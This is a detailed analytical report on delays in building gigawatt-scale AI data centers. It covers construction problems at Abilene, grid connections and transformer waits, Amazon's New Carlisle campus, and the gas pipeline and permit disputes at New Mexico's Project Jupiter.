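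The winter outages, Abilene's best-known problem, are unlikely to explain why buildings there are late. *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, a Tom's Hardware article citing Bloomberg, reports that cold weather in the site's first winter disrupted parts of the liquid cooling, which carries heat away from the chips through pipes, and forced several buildings offline for days. Cleanview, drawing on The Information, blames power equipment as well as cooling and writes that the site went down for days at a time. Only two buildings were operating that winter, so "several" can hardly mean more than two. The faults interrupted computing in finished buildings, and a few lost days can't account for months of delay in unfinished ones. They could have delayed construction indirectly if Crusoe changed the cooling design or moved engineers to repairs, but neither account reports that it did.

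Power supply is a more plausible explanation. At full load, each building needs about 150 MW of facility power. In September 2025, the site had a working 200 MW substation and five gas turbines, with five more under construction. If those ten turbines make up the 360 MW plant Crusoe had a permit for, the first five added about 180 MW. That brought the total to about 380 MW, enough for two buildings but not three. All ten would have brought it to 560 MW, enough for three buildings but not quite four.

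Building 4 and the later buildings therefore depended on a second, 1 GW substation. It looked nearly finished in January, but satellite images can't show when it began to supply power. A late start could have held up several buildings at once. Long waits for transformers have delayed other sites, but neither Cleanview nor Epoch AI reports a late delivery at Abilene. The visible shortfall was in chillers, and the images don't show whether the supplier was late or Crusoe wasn't ready to install them.

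A shortage of workers looks less likely. Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 construction workers at Abilene in September 2025, and Crusoe put the daily number at 7,000 two months later.

Crusoe's practice of building quickly and correcting mistakes afterward, which The Information called "fail and iterate", may also have contributed. An OpenAI engineer told the publication that the approach "has definitely not been cheap". The first two buildings fit this pattern, going up in record time and then breaking down in their first winter. It is not documented whether repairs to them slowed the later buildings. Crusoe has since adopted more repeatable construction methods and opened a $200 million factory for small modular data centers, according to The Business Index's *Crusoe Built OpenAI's Biggest Data Center Now It's Betting on Tiny Ones* (2026).

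The cost of the approach is hard to separate from the cost of the power plants. Lochmiller told Stanford students that Crusoe's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview compares this with $9–11 billion for a typical powered shell, which covers only the building.

Lochmiller's figure and Cleanview's range may be based on different measures of power. According to Sacra, Crusoe and its partners financed Abilene with $9.6 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity. That is about $12 billion per gigawatt if divided by the site's 1.2 GW of facility power, far below Lochmiller's figure, and nearly $18 billion if divided by its 824 MW of IT power. Lochmiller was therefore probably counting IT power. If Cleanview's range refers to facility power, Abilene's extra cost is much smaller than it looks.

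The delays were also partly due to the original schedule, which gave Crusoe about 15 months, from March 2025 to mid-2026, to finish six buildings. Building 2 alone had taken about that long, on a site with a quarter as many buildings to equip and power. Crusoe had good reason to expect to work somewhat faster with experience, but the schedule left almost no room for a late substation or a bad winter.

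### The expansion that OpenAI turned down

From mid-2025, Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI also discussed expanding the campus. Some accounts describe an expansion from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, and others describe an extra 600 MW. These are probably the same project, because at Abilene's ratio of IT power to facility power, 600 MW of computers would need about 870 MW in total, bringing the campus to nearly 2.1 GW.

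OpenAI declined the space early in 2026. The Information reported that Oracle still planned to expand the site for a different AI customer, but dropped that plan a few weeks later. Bloomberg first reported the story on March 6, and much of the coverage soon described the expansion simply as "canceled".

Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" but did not say whether the expansion had been dropped. Its reply covered the existing buildings and its wider agreement to develop 4.5 GW for OpenAI. Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow then clarified that the companies had dropped the expansion lease and that the wider agreement remained on track. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reconstructs the exchange and reports that a screenshot in which an insider seemed to confirm the cancellation was fake.

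The explanations for OpenAI's decision differ, partly because Oracle made a separate decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*, the extra power would not have been available for at least a year. The Information called the wait for power the "real reason" for OpenAI's decision. The later construction schedule for the land is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* cites filings that give completion dates of September and November 2027 for the two buildings there, about a year and a half after the story broke. However, construction alone could take that long, since crews began clearing the land only in November 2025.

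The wait for power also meant that OpenAI would have been putting Blackwell chips into buildings that opened after their successor, Vera Rubin, had gone on sale. Tom's Hardware puts Rubin's cost per token, the unit of text that a model processes, at about a tenth of Blackwell's. The Decoder reports that OpenAI preferred to buy Rubin chips for a different data center.

But a preference for newer chips doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI left Abilene, because those chips could have gone there too. Epoch AI expects the current tenant to install Rubin chips in the same buildings. OpenAI presumably thought it could get power sooner, or better terms, somewhere else.

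Bloomberg put more emphasis on money, reporting that the talks broke down over financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts of how much capacity it needed. Oracle was reportedly carrying more than $100 billion of debt, and its free cash flow had turned negative. Financing troubles would help explain why Oracle gave up the expansion even though it had another customer in mind. OpenAI could still have left earlier because of the power.

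The changing forecasts probably don't mean that demand is falling, since a forecast can change in timing or location while the total keeps growing. The Information rejected that reading, and OpenAI's later commitments to about 11 GW in Georgia and Ohio are strong evidence against it. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, said the company had considered expanding Abilene further but chose to put the capacity elsewhere. He had an obvious interest in presenting the outcome as a choice, but the new sites support his account.

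Some coverage also listed the winter outage as a reason. Bloomberg reported that reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe, although both companies said they were working together well. None of these accounts shows that the outage influenced OpenAI. The late power is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's decision, and financing seems the most likely reason for Oracle's.

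Crusoe soon found another tenant. Nvidia paid it a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about leasing it, reportedly to keep its rival AMD's chips out of the site. Meta never confirmed a deal. On March 27, Crusoe announced in a press release, reposted by OurCrowd (2026), that it would build a 900 MW campus for Microsoft next to the Oracle and OpenAI site, with two buildings and an on-site power plant. Microsoft had earlier been the intended middleman between Oracle and OpenAI at Abilene.

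The dropped expansion did not delay the eight original buildings. Work on them continued, and OpenAI kept its claim to all of them. Their lateness has to be measured against their own delivery dates. OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe never finalized the expansion lease, so Crusoe had no agreed delivery date to miss for the extra space. Even if OpenAI had taken that space, it would still have been waiting for it in September 2026, because the buildings now going up there are not due until late 2027.

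## Grid connections and electrical equipment

OpenAI most likely turned down more space at Abilene because the power for it would have come too late. Many developers face similar waits, because a contractor can build a data center in 12 to 18 months, while the utility may need several years to study the request, build the lines and obtain the equipment. Yet the first gigawatt data center to open, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, runs on grid power, according to Cleanview.

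### From request to power

Interconnection, the process of joining a site to the grid, starts when a project's developer, or sometimes a partner, asks a utility for a certain number of megawatts at a certain place. The developer usually makes the request. At a 1 GW campus planned for Childress County, Texas, the energy company Lancium will own the land and secure the connection, while Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data center. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Buildout Faces the Execution Test* notes that Abilene followed the same model.

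A data center's grid connection request has to cover power for the whole facility, so it is larger than what the computers will use. For example, the developer Hut 8 has secured 1,000 MW from the utility AEP Texas for a campus in Nueces County, where its leases total 704 MW of IT capacity.

Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then model the grid with the new site attached. They check whether any line or transformer would overload at peak demand, whether the voltage would stay steady, and whether the system could keep running if a line or power plant failed. The grid also needs enough generation. In July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid from the Mid-Atlantic into the Midwest, was 6.8 GW short of the supply it needed for reliable service at peak times.

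The engineers also have to consider what happens if a large site suddenly stops drawing power. In the summer of 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Ashburn, Virginia, caused data centers to switch to their backup supplies, cutting demand on PJM's grid by more than 3 GW within seconds. That was about 3% of the grid's total demand, enough to disturb voltage and frequency across the region, though Data Center Frontier reports no lasting harm. A similar event in July 2024 cut demand by about 1.5 GW.

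The studies produce a list of upgrades, and the utility and the customer then negotiate a contract that sets how much power the customer will buy and from when, who pays for the upgrades, and what happens if the customer leaves early. OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power runs for 25 years, and OpenAI says it will cover the infrastructure costs. Utilities want such commitments because they could otherwise build a substation for a customer who never arrives. In Wisconsin, Oracle may have to put up more than $7 billion in collateral for a proposed 1 GW campus, partly because of its credit rating. Oracle has challenged the rules that prevent utilities from waiving the requirement.

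Once a contract is in place, the utility can order equipment and start building. A new transmission line needs a route, land rights and usually the approval of state regulators. A substation at the end of the line lowers the voltage so that the campus can distribute power among its buildings.

Utilities deliver power to a campus in stages, as they will for OpenAI in Georgia and Ohio, because they finish the lines and substations one after another. This also suits the customer, since a campus fills with computers gradually.

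A customer can sometimes get connected sooner by accepting a less reliable supply. The International Energy Agency (IEA) recommends that grid operators explore "non-firm" connections, which let them cut a site's power when the grid is under strain. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also suggests offering faster connections to data centers that agree to reduce their demand when asked. OpenAI made this kind of concession in Georgia, where it promised to draw less power at peak hours.

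### Why a gigawatt usually needs new lines

The current in a power line depends on the power it carries and on its voltage. For the three-phase supply that large customers use, and ignoring some smaller effects:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

At 138,000 volts, a common voltage for American transmission lines, a 30 MW site draws about 125 amperes. A 1 GW campus would draw nearly 4,200, far more than an ordinary line at that voltage can carry. Heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the campus's current would produce about 1,100 times as much heat in the same wire.

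Raising the voltage to 345,000 volts lowers the campus's current to about 1,700 amperes, which a single strong line may be able to carry. But engineers have to assume that any line can fail, so the campus needs at least two routes, each able to carry the load if the other is out. The lines farther away must also have enough spare capacity to bring a gigawatt to that part of the grid. Few places do, so a campus of this size usually needs new transmission.

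A site of a few tens of megawatts may need only a short line to an existing substation. In Kane County, Illinois, for example, a developer has asked the utility Commonwealth Edison for 48 MW. But if the substation or the lines feeding it have no spare capacity, even a small customer has to wait for new equipment. Anthropic reportedly looked for 20–30 MW in Britain, where Nscale encountered this problem at Loughton.

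### How long the wait is

In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as many as seven, according to Cleanview. Cleanview describes this as part of a surge in requests between 2022 and 2024, so someone applying today may face a different wait. Ohio's largest utility received so many requests that it stopped taking them.

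The best public measure for Texas is the size of the connection queue. The grid operator counted about 63 GW of requests from large customers in December 2024, 130 GW in April 2025, more than 230 GW in January 2026 and more than 410 GW in April 2026. These totals don't translate directly into a waiting time because so many of the requests are speculative. But engineers may have to study a speculative request before its developer gives up, which leaves less time for the serious ones. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* also attributes connection delays to the growing number of projects, which strains planning and regulatory systems. In many countries a connection can take five to ten years.

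On November 19, 2026, the IEA projected in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that data centers would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 if governments kept to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025.

The agency also counted 93 large "AI factories", data centers designed for AI, with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). That is roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom, 东方财富网 noted. In some of the main growth markets, all the planned data centers together would need more power than everyone there now uses at peak times.

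*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where data center plans far exceed what the grid can support. Denmark and Finland are in the Nordic region, where OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly looking for small sites, so power is not plentiful everywhere there.

According to Asianet Newsable, the IEA lists grid delays alongside shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, so a developer with a grid connection may still have to wait for any of the other three. The summary line of Morales's article, "The real bottleneck isn't AI chips, but power grids," makes a stronger claim than these reported findings.

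### Transformers, switchgear and circuit breakers

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Utilities send power over long distances at high voltage to reduce the current and therefore the losses. Transformers at the campus substation then lower the voltage, and smaller ones near the buildings lower it again. A circuit breaker cuts off the current within a fraction of a second when a fault such as a short circuit occurs, before it can damage other equipment. Switchgear is the assembly of breakers, switches and metal conductors that directs power around a site and lets workers isolate one part for repair. A building needs all three before anyone can safely turn it on.

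Large transformers usually take the longest to arrive. Manufacturers design each one for a particular project and test it individually, according to the trade fair CWIEME Berlin. They make smaller distribution transformers in much larger numbers, and waits for those peaked above 100 weeks in 2023 and have since eased.

The average wait for a power transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Demand had grown faster than factory capacity. Between 2019 and 2025, demand rose by 116% for substation transformers and by 274% for the units that connect power plants to the grid. Power Magazine cites an estimated American shortfall in 2025 of 30% for power transformers and 10% for distribution transformers. It also cites a 77% rise in the price of power transformers since 2019.

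Estimates of the current wait differ. In May, pv magazine (2026) reported that PwC analysts said high-capacity units could take up to four years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives the most precise averages, but they date from the second quarter of 2025. For circuit breakers, Virtue Market Research's *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times* gives ranges for 2024–2025, but it is a weaker source and provides little detail on the shortage of electronic components it cites as the cause.

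| Equipment | Wait | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-capacity transformers | Up to 4 years | May 2026 | PwC, in pv magazine |
| Largest power transformers | More than 24 months | 2026 | Rystad Energy |
| Most power transformers | More than 12 months | 2026 | Rystad Energy |
| Power transformers, average | 128 weeks (about 29 months) | Mid-2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Switchgear, average | 44 weeks (about 10 months) | Mid-2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
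| High-voltage circuit breakers | 12–18 months | 2024–2025 | Virtue Market Research |

These figures are mostly compatible, because an average of two and a half years can include both one-year and four-year waits. They are less consistent with The Standard's claim that transformers took 24 to 30 months even before 2020. That range may refer only to the largest units. If so, the wait for an ordinary transformer has grown more sharply than The Standard implies.

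It is unclear whether the shortage is easing. Wood Mackenzie found that the average wait for power transformers fell by ten weeks in one quarter of 2025, and Rystad Energy expected factories able to make nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of transformers a year to open in 2026, mainly in the United States. (A gigavolt-ampere is roughly the capacity needed to carry a gigawatt.) But the IEA found that supply had tightened over the past year. New factories also need time to reach full output. Each new gigawatt of data centers needs several gigavolt-amperes of transformers, because electricity passes through several of them between the power plant and the computer.

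Small sites can get transformers somewhat sooner. A 30 MW site needs a medium-sized transformer, for which Virtue Market Research gives a wait of 18 to 30 months, compared with 30 to 50 months or more for the largest. Leasing a building with a transformer already installed saves more time. Generating power on site doesn't avoid the wait, since a gas plant usually needs transformers too. Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for those at 143 weeks.

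### One late transformer

A long wait for equipment need not delay a data center if the developer orders early enough, but a wait longer than the developer planned for can. Suppose a developer orders a transformer in January 2026 for a 100 MW building and expects it in 128 weeks, the mid-2025 average. Construction starts a year after the order and takes 18 months. The table compares this plan with a four-year wait for the transformer.

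| Step | Plan | Transformer takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| Order the transformer | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Start construction | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Finish the building | End of June 2028 | End of June 2028 |
| Receive the transformer | Mid-June 2028 | Start of January 2030 |
| Install and test it (2 months) | Mid-August 2028 | Start of March 2030 |
| Install computers and commission the building (3 months) | Mid-November 2028 | Start of June 2030 |

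The builders finish on time in both cases, but in the second the building has no power for 20 months and opens about a year and a half late. At Cleanview's typical cost for a powered shell, the building would cost about $1 billion. Data Center Frontier notes that bonds for a Meta campus in El Paso were reportedly offered at yields above 7%. At 7%, the interest on $1 billion over 20 months would be about $117 million. Any chips bought for the original opening date would also be losing value.

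The developer might be able to borrow capacity from another transformer on the campus or bring in temporary generators. Large companies can also reserve factory slots before they know which site will need the equipment. This protects them but lengthens the wait for other buyers, and Wood Mackenzie links the rush for slots to delays and cancellations.

### New Carlisle, Indiana

Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, in northern Indiana, is part of Project Rainier, its program to supply computing to Anthropic. Amazon owns the site and the Trainium2 chips, which it designed. The site covers 1,200 acres and will eventually draw 2.2 GW, according to DataCenterNews.

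Crews began clearing land in the northern section in February 2024 and in the southern section that June. According to Cleanview, Amazon finished the first 500 MW in June 2025, and satellite images show that the campus passed 1 GW in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives a timeline of each building's IT power.

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW |
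| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW |
| March 2028 (forecast) | 1–32 | 1,925 MW |

The two accounts agree when both are expressed as facility power. Epoch AI usually adds 20% for a hyperscaler's cooling and losses, which brings 398 MW to about 480 MW and 910 MW to about 1.09 GW.

Most of the dates are estimates, however. Epoch AI assumed the first buildings were operating because their roofs had been complete for more than five months, and it dated later buildings partly by how long the earlier ones had taken. The best confirmation came in October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. The first seven buildings hold about that many.

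New Carlisle was ahead of Abilene partly because it started earlier. Both campuses had their first buildings running about 16 months after land clearing began, but Amazon had seven ready at New Carlisle by then, while Crusoe had one or two at Abilene. Amazon reached 910 MW of IT power 25 months after clearing began. If Epoch AI's November estimate for Abilene is right, Crusoe reached 824 MW after 29 months, and about half of Amazon's eight-month lead came from its earlier start. If the count for New Carlisle instead started in June 2024, when work on its southern section began, Amazon would have taken 21 months, and its faster construction would explain the whole lead.

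Early access to power is a likely reason for the speed. DataCenterNews reports that Amazon chose the location for its access to transmission lines and worked with the utility Indiana Michigan Power on the high-voltage equipment. Neither Cleanview nor Epoch AI says when Amazon secured the power. But if the connection took at least two years, the shorter of the Northern Virginia figures, Amazon must have applied by mid-2023 to have 500 MW in June 2025.

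Later applicants may find it harder to connect to the grid. Government Technology reports that Indiana Michigan Power expects new data centers to use twice as much electricity by 2030 as all its current customers combined. Amazon may have taken capacity that was already available, leaving others to wait for new lines.

New Carlisle's building design probably helped as well. At Abilene, the missing chillers were the clearest sign that buildings weren't ready. New Carlisle, like many Amazon sites, is cooled with outside air and has little external cooling equipment. Its first 16 buildings average 57 MW of IT power each, compared with 103 MW at Abilene, so Amazon could open the campus in smaller steps.

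Buildings 17 and 18 are a partial exception. In June 2026 they had roofs, but the cooling units beside them were unfinished. Epoch AI assumed they would open nine months after getting roofs, instead of its usual five. The longer estimate fits the idea that external cooling slows construction, but can't confirm it because the extra months are an assumption.

Amazon also had more experience. Blackridge Research's *AWS Project Rainier* lists Josh Sallabedra, who had worked on Amazon's data centers for 14 years, as the person in charge of the site. Crusoe, by contrast, had never built anything on the scale of Abilene. Amazon changed the building designs partway through to speed up the work. Because it was the owner, cloud company and chip supplier, it had fewer contracts to negotiate than Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI did. But in 2025, Indiana's environmental regulator issued a temporary halt order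 over unauthorized damage to wetlands, and Amazon was still revising its applications in January 2026.

Cleanview concludes that "grid power, not jet engines" delivered the first gigawatt data center. The available evidence supports this for New Carlisle, although Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station* lists an Amazon-owned power station there, based on an air permit. The entry may refer to backup generators, which also need air permits and are visible in the satellite images.

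The comparison with Abilene is less clear because Abilene didn't rely only on on-site power. Its later buildings depended on a second grid substation, so if that substation was late, part of Abilene's delay was also a grid delay. The two campuses also differ in cooling, chips, ownership and starting date, so comparing only these two can't isolate the effect of the power source.

New Carlisle is also a favorable example of a grid-connected site because it got its connection. A developer who applied in Northern Virginia in 2024 and faces a seven-year wait won't be connected until 2031, so its campus can't be compared with Abilene until then.

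## Building gas power on site: New Mexico and Shackelford County

A developer who can't wait for a grid connection can build a natural gas power plant beside the data center. OpenAI's partners have done this on a larger scale than anyone else. By Cleanview's count, the companies building Stargate sites are adding 6.8 GW of their own generation, more than the peak demand of any American city except New York. About 5 GW of that is at two plants, one in Shackelford County, Texas, and the other at Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico.

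The main reason for building gas power on site was speed. OpenAI also wanted a gigawatt or more in one place, which few utilities could supply soon. Oracle, the tenant at Project Jupiter, gives another reason in *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (Pitcock, 2026), which says that a plant independent of the local grid would not affect residents' electricity bills.

A developer who generates power on site has to arrange the fuel, pollution permits and backup that a utility would normally handle, and any of these can delay the campus.

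### What a private power plant needs

A 1 GW plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity uses about 160 million cubic feet of gas a day. Only a connection to a long-distance pipeline can reliably supply that much.

It also needs an air permit, because gas plants emit nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. State regulators model how the pollution will spread and compare the result with legal limits. Approval times vary widely. Texas approved the gas plant at Abilene six days after Crusoe applied, according to Cleanview. Project Jupiter's developers first applied in November 2025 and were still waiting almost a year later.

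An isolated campus also needs spare machines, because it can't rely on the hundreds of other power plants on a grid when one fails. Suppose a 1 GW campus must have full power even when one machine is under repair and another breaks down. With 500 MW turbines, it needs four, which gives it twice as much capacity as its demand. With 36 MW turbines, it needs 30, which gives it only 8% more capacity than its demand. With engines of just under 4 MW, two spares would add less than 1%, but the campus would need more than two because several of the 260 or so engines would usually be out of service at once.

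Sudden swings in demand may be the hardest problem. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so a campus's power draw can change by a large fraction within a second. When the load on a generator drops, the generator speeds up, and the frequency of its current rises. For a plant with spinning generators, the initial rate is:

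change in frequency per second = normal frequency × power imbalance ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity)

H is the number of seconds that the energy stored in the spinning parts could supply the plant's full output. If H is 4 seconds and the normal frequency is 60 hertz, the American standard, a 300 MW drop in demand at a 1 GW on-site plant makes the frequency start to rise by 2.25 hertz per second. The same drop on a 100 GW grid would raise it by about 0.02 hertz per second. Generators usually disconnect to prevent damage when the frequency is a few hertz off, so the on-site plant has a second or two to react.

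Developers can smooth the swings in power demand with batteries, or have the chips do pointless calculations during the pauses. Fuel cells have no spinning parts to absorb these swings, so a campus that runs on them needs electronics and stored energy from the start.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

The most efficient large gas plants, called combined-cycle plants, burn gas in one turbine and use its hot exhaust to make steam for a second. As AI demand grew, the wait for this equipment rose to as much as seven years. The three largest manufacturers had lost money when an earlier gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and Cleanview reports that they did not plan to expand production much this time.

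Developers therefore turned to smaller machines, including aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive generators. Crusoe ordered ten for Abilene in December 2024 and had five in place in September 2025, but waits grew quickly once other developers placed similar orders. Vantage chose piston engines for Shackelford County, and a developer in New Jersey went to a Norwegian maker of cruise ship engines.

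Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They still release carbon dioxide but much less of some other pollutants. Bloom Energy, the supplier for Project Jupiter, builds its plants from units of roughly 0.3 MW, so 2.45 GW would take about 8,000 of them. Before the AI boom, its customers were mostly businesses that needed a few megawatts. The New Mexico plant would be about 2,400 times as large as one at a Honda office park that Bloom features on its website.

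The efficiencies in the table are typical values.

| Machine | Size of one unit | Wait for delivery | Gas energy turned into electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle turbine | Several hundred MW | Up to 7 years | About 60% |
| Aeroderivative turbine | About 36 MW at Abilene | About 9 months for Abilene's first five; longer since | About 40% |
| Piston engine | Just under 4 MW in Shackelford County | Unclear | About 45% |
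| Fuel cell | About 0.3 MW | Unclear | 50–60% |

Manufacturers negotiate prices privately, so the purchase costs of the four are hard to compare, but fuel costs are easier. A 1 GW plant running all year at 40% efficiency uses about 25 trillion British thermal units (Btu) more gas than one at 60%. At $4 per million Btu, the extra gas costs $100 million a year. A gigawatt campus can cost $50 billion including its chips, and 7% interest on that amount reaches $100 million in less than 11 days. A developer can therefore justify a less efficient machine if it arrives even a few weeks sooner.

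### How much on-site power adds to the cost

Cleanview argues that on-site power is expensive by comparing Crusoe's $19.2 billion per gigawatt, which includes the gas plants, with the $9–11 billion per gigawatt of a typical powered shell, which does not include power plants. The occupant of a grid-connected shell also pays for power plants, but gradually, through the electricity bill. A company with its own plant pays for it at the outset and afterward buys mainly gas and maintenance. Part of the gap therefore comes from paying for the plant earlier.

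Crusoe's figure is also probably per gigawatt of IT power. Using Abilene's ratio of IT power to facility power, it converts to about $13.2 billion per gigawatt of facility power. If the range for powered shells refers to facility power, the gap shrinks from $8–10 billion to about $2–4 billion, a plausible cost for a gas plant with spare machines.

If the range refers to IT power instead, the gas plant would have cost around $6–7 billion for each gigawatt the campus draws. That is at least twice what large gas plants have recently cost American utilities, so the smaller gap is more likely. That gap is 4–8% of the $50 billion that a gigawatt campus can cost, which is a reasonable price for opening a year early, but only if the power plant itself is on time.

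Cleanview adds that one of Amazon's development partners plans to spend less than half Crusoe's figure on a grid-connected project in Texas. The partner's figure is a budget for an unfinished project and may have the same problem with units.

### Project Jupiter and its pipeline

Project Jupiter is in Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, close to El Paso and the Mexican border. Stack Infrastructure, owned by the investment firm Blue Owl, is developing it with BorderPlex Digital Assets. Oracle is the tenant and OpenAI will use the computers. The developers have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings on 1,400 acres, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

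The campus's fuel cells have a capacity of 2.45 GW, which some coverage mistakenly gives as its computing power. With Epoch AI's usual assumptions about overhead, the fuel cells could support 1.75 to 2.04 GW of IT power, or less if some are spares.

The gas has to come through a pipeline that does not exist yet. On January 29, 2026, Transwestern, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for permission to build it. The pipeline, called the Green Chile Project, would be 17.77 miles long and 24 inches wide (Federal Register, 2026). It would carry up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day. At full output, the fuel cells would use nearly all of that if they turned half of the gas's energy into electricity. Early plans put the pipeline's cost at $60 million.

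Part of the pipeline's route crosses state trust land, which New Mexico manages to raise money for schools and other public institutions. Stephanie Garcia Richard, the elected land commissioner, decides who may use it. She rejected the pipeline in March 2026 and again on July 15, after Energy Transfer asked her to reconsider (Schulz, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*).

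She objected to more than the 17 miles of pipe, writing that the project would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" and calling its burden on the state's water and natural resources "extreme". She also expected the pipeline to bring in very little revenue (D’Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). A different route for the gas would address her objection about trust land but not those about water and emissions.

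Federal land was less of a problem. In May, the Bureau of Land Management sped up its own review and approved construction work, according to Construction Owners' *BLM Expedites Green Chile Pipeline Review for New Mexico Project Jupiter* (2026).

### The other ways to get gas

ServerNews, summarizing a July post by SemiAnalysis, describes four ways the companies tried to get around the obstacles and explains why each had failed or would fall short.

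Transwestern originally filed its request with FERC under the "prior notice" procedure, which lets a company build a small pipeline without a full review if nobody objects within 60 days. FERC's own staff objected, and the consumer group Public Citizen filed a protest, pointing out that the pipeline's only purpose was to supply Project Jupiter. Oracle urged FERC in May to move quickly, writing that "time is of the essence". But the period for resolving the objections ended on May 13, and the request went to a full review, which SemiAnalysis expected to take 18 to 24 months.

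In June, FERC asked whether the pipeline might qualify for the Hinshaw exemption, which lets state regulators oversee some pipelines that operate within a single state. Transwestern conceded that the pipeline did not qualify.

A route around the trust land looked no better. The connection to the existing gas network is on state land, which limits the possible routes. According to SemiAnalysis, the preferred detour had already been refused, a landowner on a second route would not give permission, and nobody had surveyed a third or estimated its cost.

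The remaining option was to deliver the gas by truck. In *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, Gentin (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that in October Oracle was considering this for Project Jupiter and had already been supplying a data center in Salt Lake City by truck for more than a year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 100 MW would take about 55 truckloads a day and that trucks could support 200 MW at most. The largest known American project of this kind supplies 135 MW.

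At that rate, the full 2.45 GW would need about 1,350 trucks a day, almost one a minute. The estimate may be high, because it implies about 300,000 cubic feet per truck and a tanker of liquefied gas can carry more than twice that. But even 600 trucks a day would be impractical, so trucks can't replace the pipeline. They could start up one building the size of those at Abilene, which need about 150 MW each, or easily supply a 20–30 MW site, which would take 11 to 17 loads a day.

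SemiAnalysis concluded that Project Jupiter was the most delayed of the Stargate projects and that the gas problem could delay it by one to two years. There was strong evidence of some delay. Transwestern's contract called for the pipeline to be in service on August 15, 2026, but in mid-July the pipeline had no approved route. On August 14, Transwestern told FERC that the new date was February 1, 2027.

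Estimates of the delay range from less than six months to as much as two years, largely because of different expectations about FERC's review. A full review lasting 18 to 24 months from May 13 would end between November 2027 and May 2028, well after Transwestern hopes to be delivering gas. SemiAnalysis may have been too pessimistic about this step. Four days after ServerNews summarized SemiAnalysis's estimate, FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) set a timetable for a study that is usually much shorter than a full environmental impact statement. By October 5, FERC had published its assessment, and New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was challenging it.

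Torrez argues that FERC looked at the pipeline but ignored the emissions of the data center it would serve, which he compares to considering a car's fuel line while ignoring "the emissions coming out of the tailpipe" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). He wants a full impact statement. If FERC or a court agrees, SemiAnalysis's longer estimate becomes realistic again.

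FERC's approval could also weaken the land commissioner's veto. In a 2021 case about a New Jersey pipeline, the US Supreme Court ruled that a company with FERC's approval can take state-owned land by eminent domain if it pays for the land. Transwestern might still face a lawsuit over the trust land, which would make the February date hard to meet.

### The air permit

Even with a pipeline, the plant can't run without its air permit, and the application has changed repeatedly. The original plan was for two natural gas plants. In December, the public radio station KANW (2025) reported that the New Mexico Environment Department had found the applications incomplete and given the developer until January 19 to add information. In March, the department ordered a public hearing, which delayed its decision by several months (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project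 Jupiter air permits*).

In April, after public pressure, Oracle and BorderPlex replaced the planned turbines and diesel generators with Bloom's fuel cells. The change probably made the permit easier to win but required a new application, and in July Oracle wrote to the department in support of that application. By then, the projected greenhouse gas emissions were 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's, according to *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026).

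The hearing officer first set the hearing for October 19. The developer's lawyers objected that this would leave the department too little time before its November 23 deadline. The officer replied that the case was complex and that he would rather extend the deadline, but days later he moved the hearing to September, according to News From The States.

A Santa Fe group called New Energy Economy then asked the state Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that a hearing on the power plant was premature while the pipeline lacked approval. The court paused the hearing in August (KANW, 2026). *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026) reports that the court unanimously lifted the pause and rejected the challenge on September 17. The November deadline did not change, so the pause left several fewer weeks to meet it.

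### Oracle's force majeure notice

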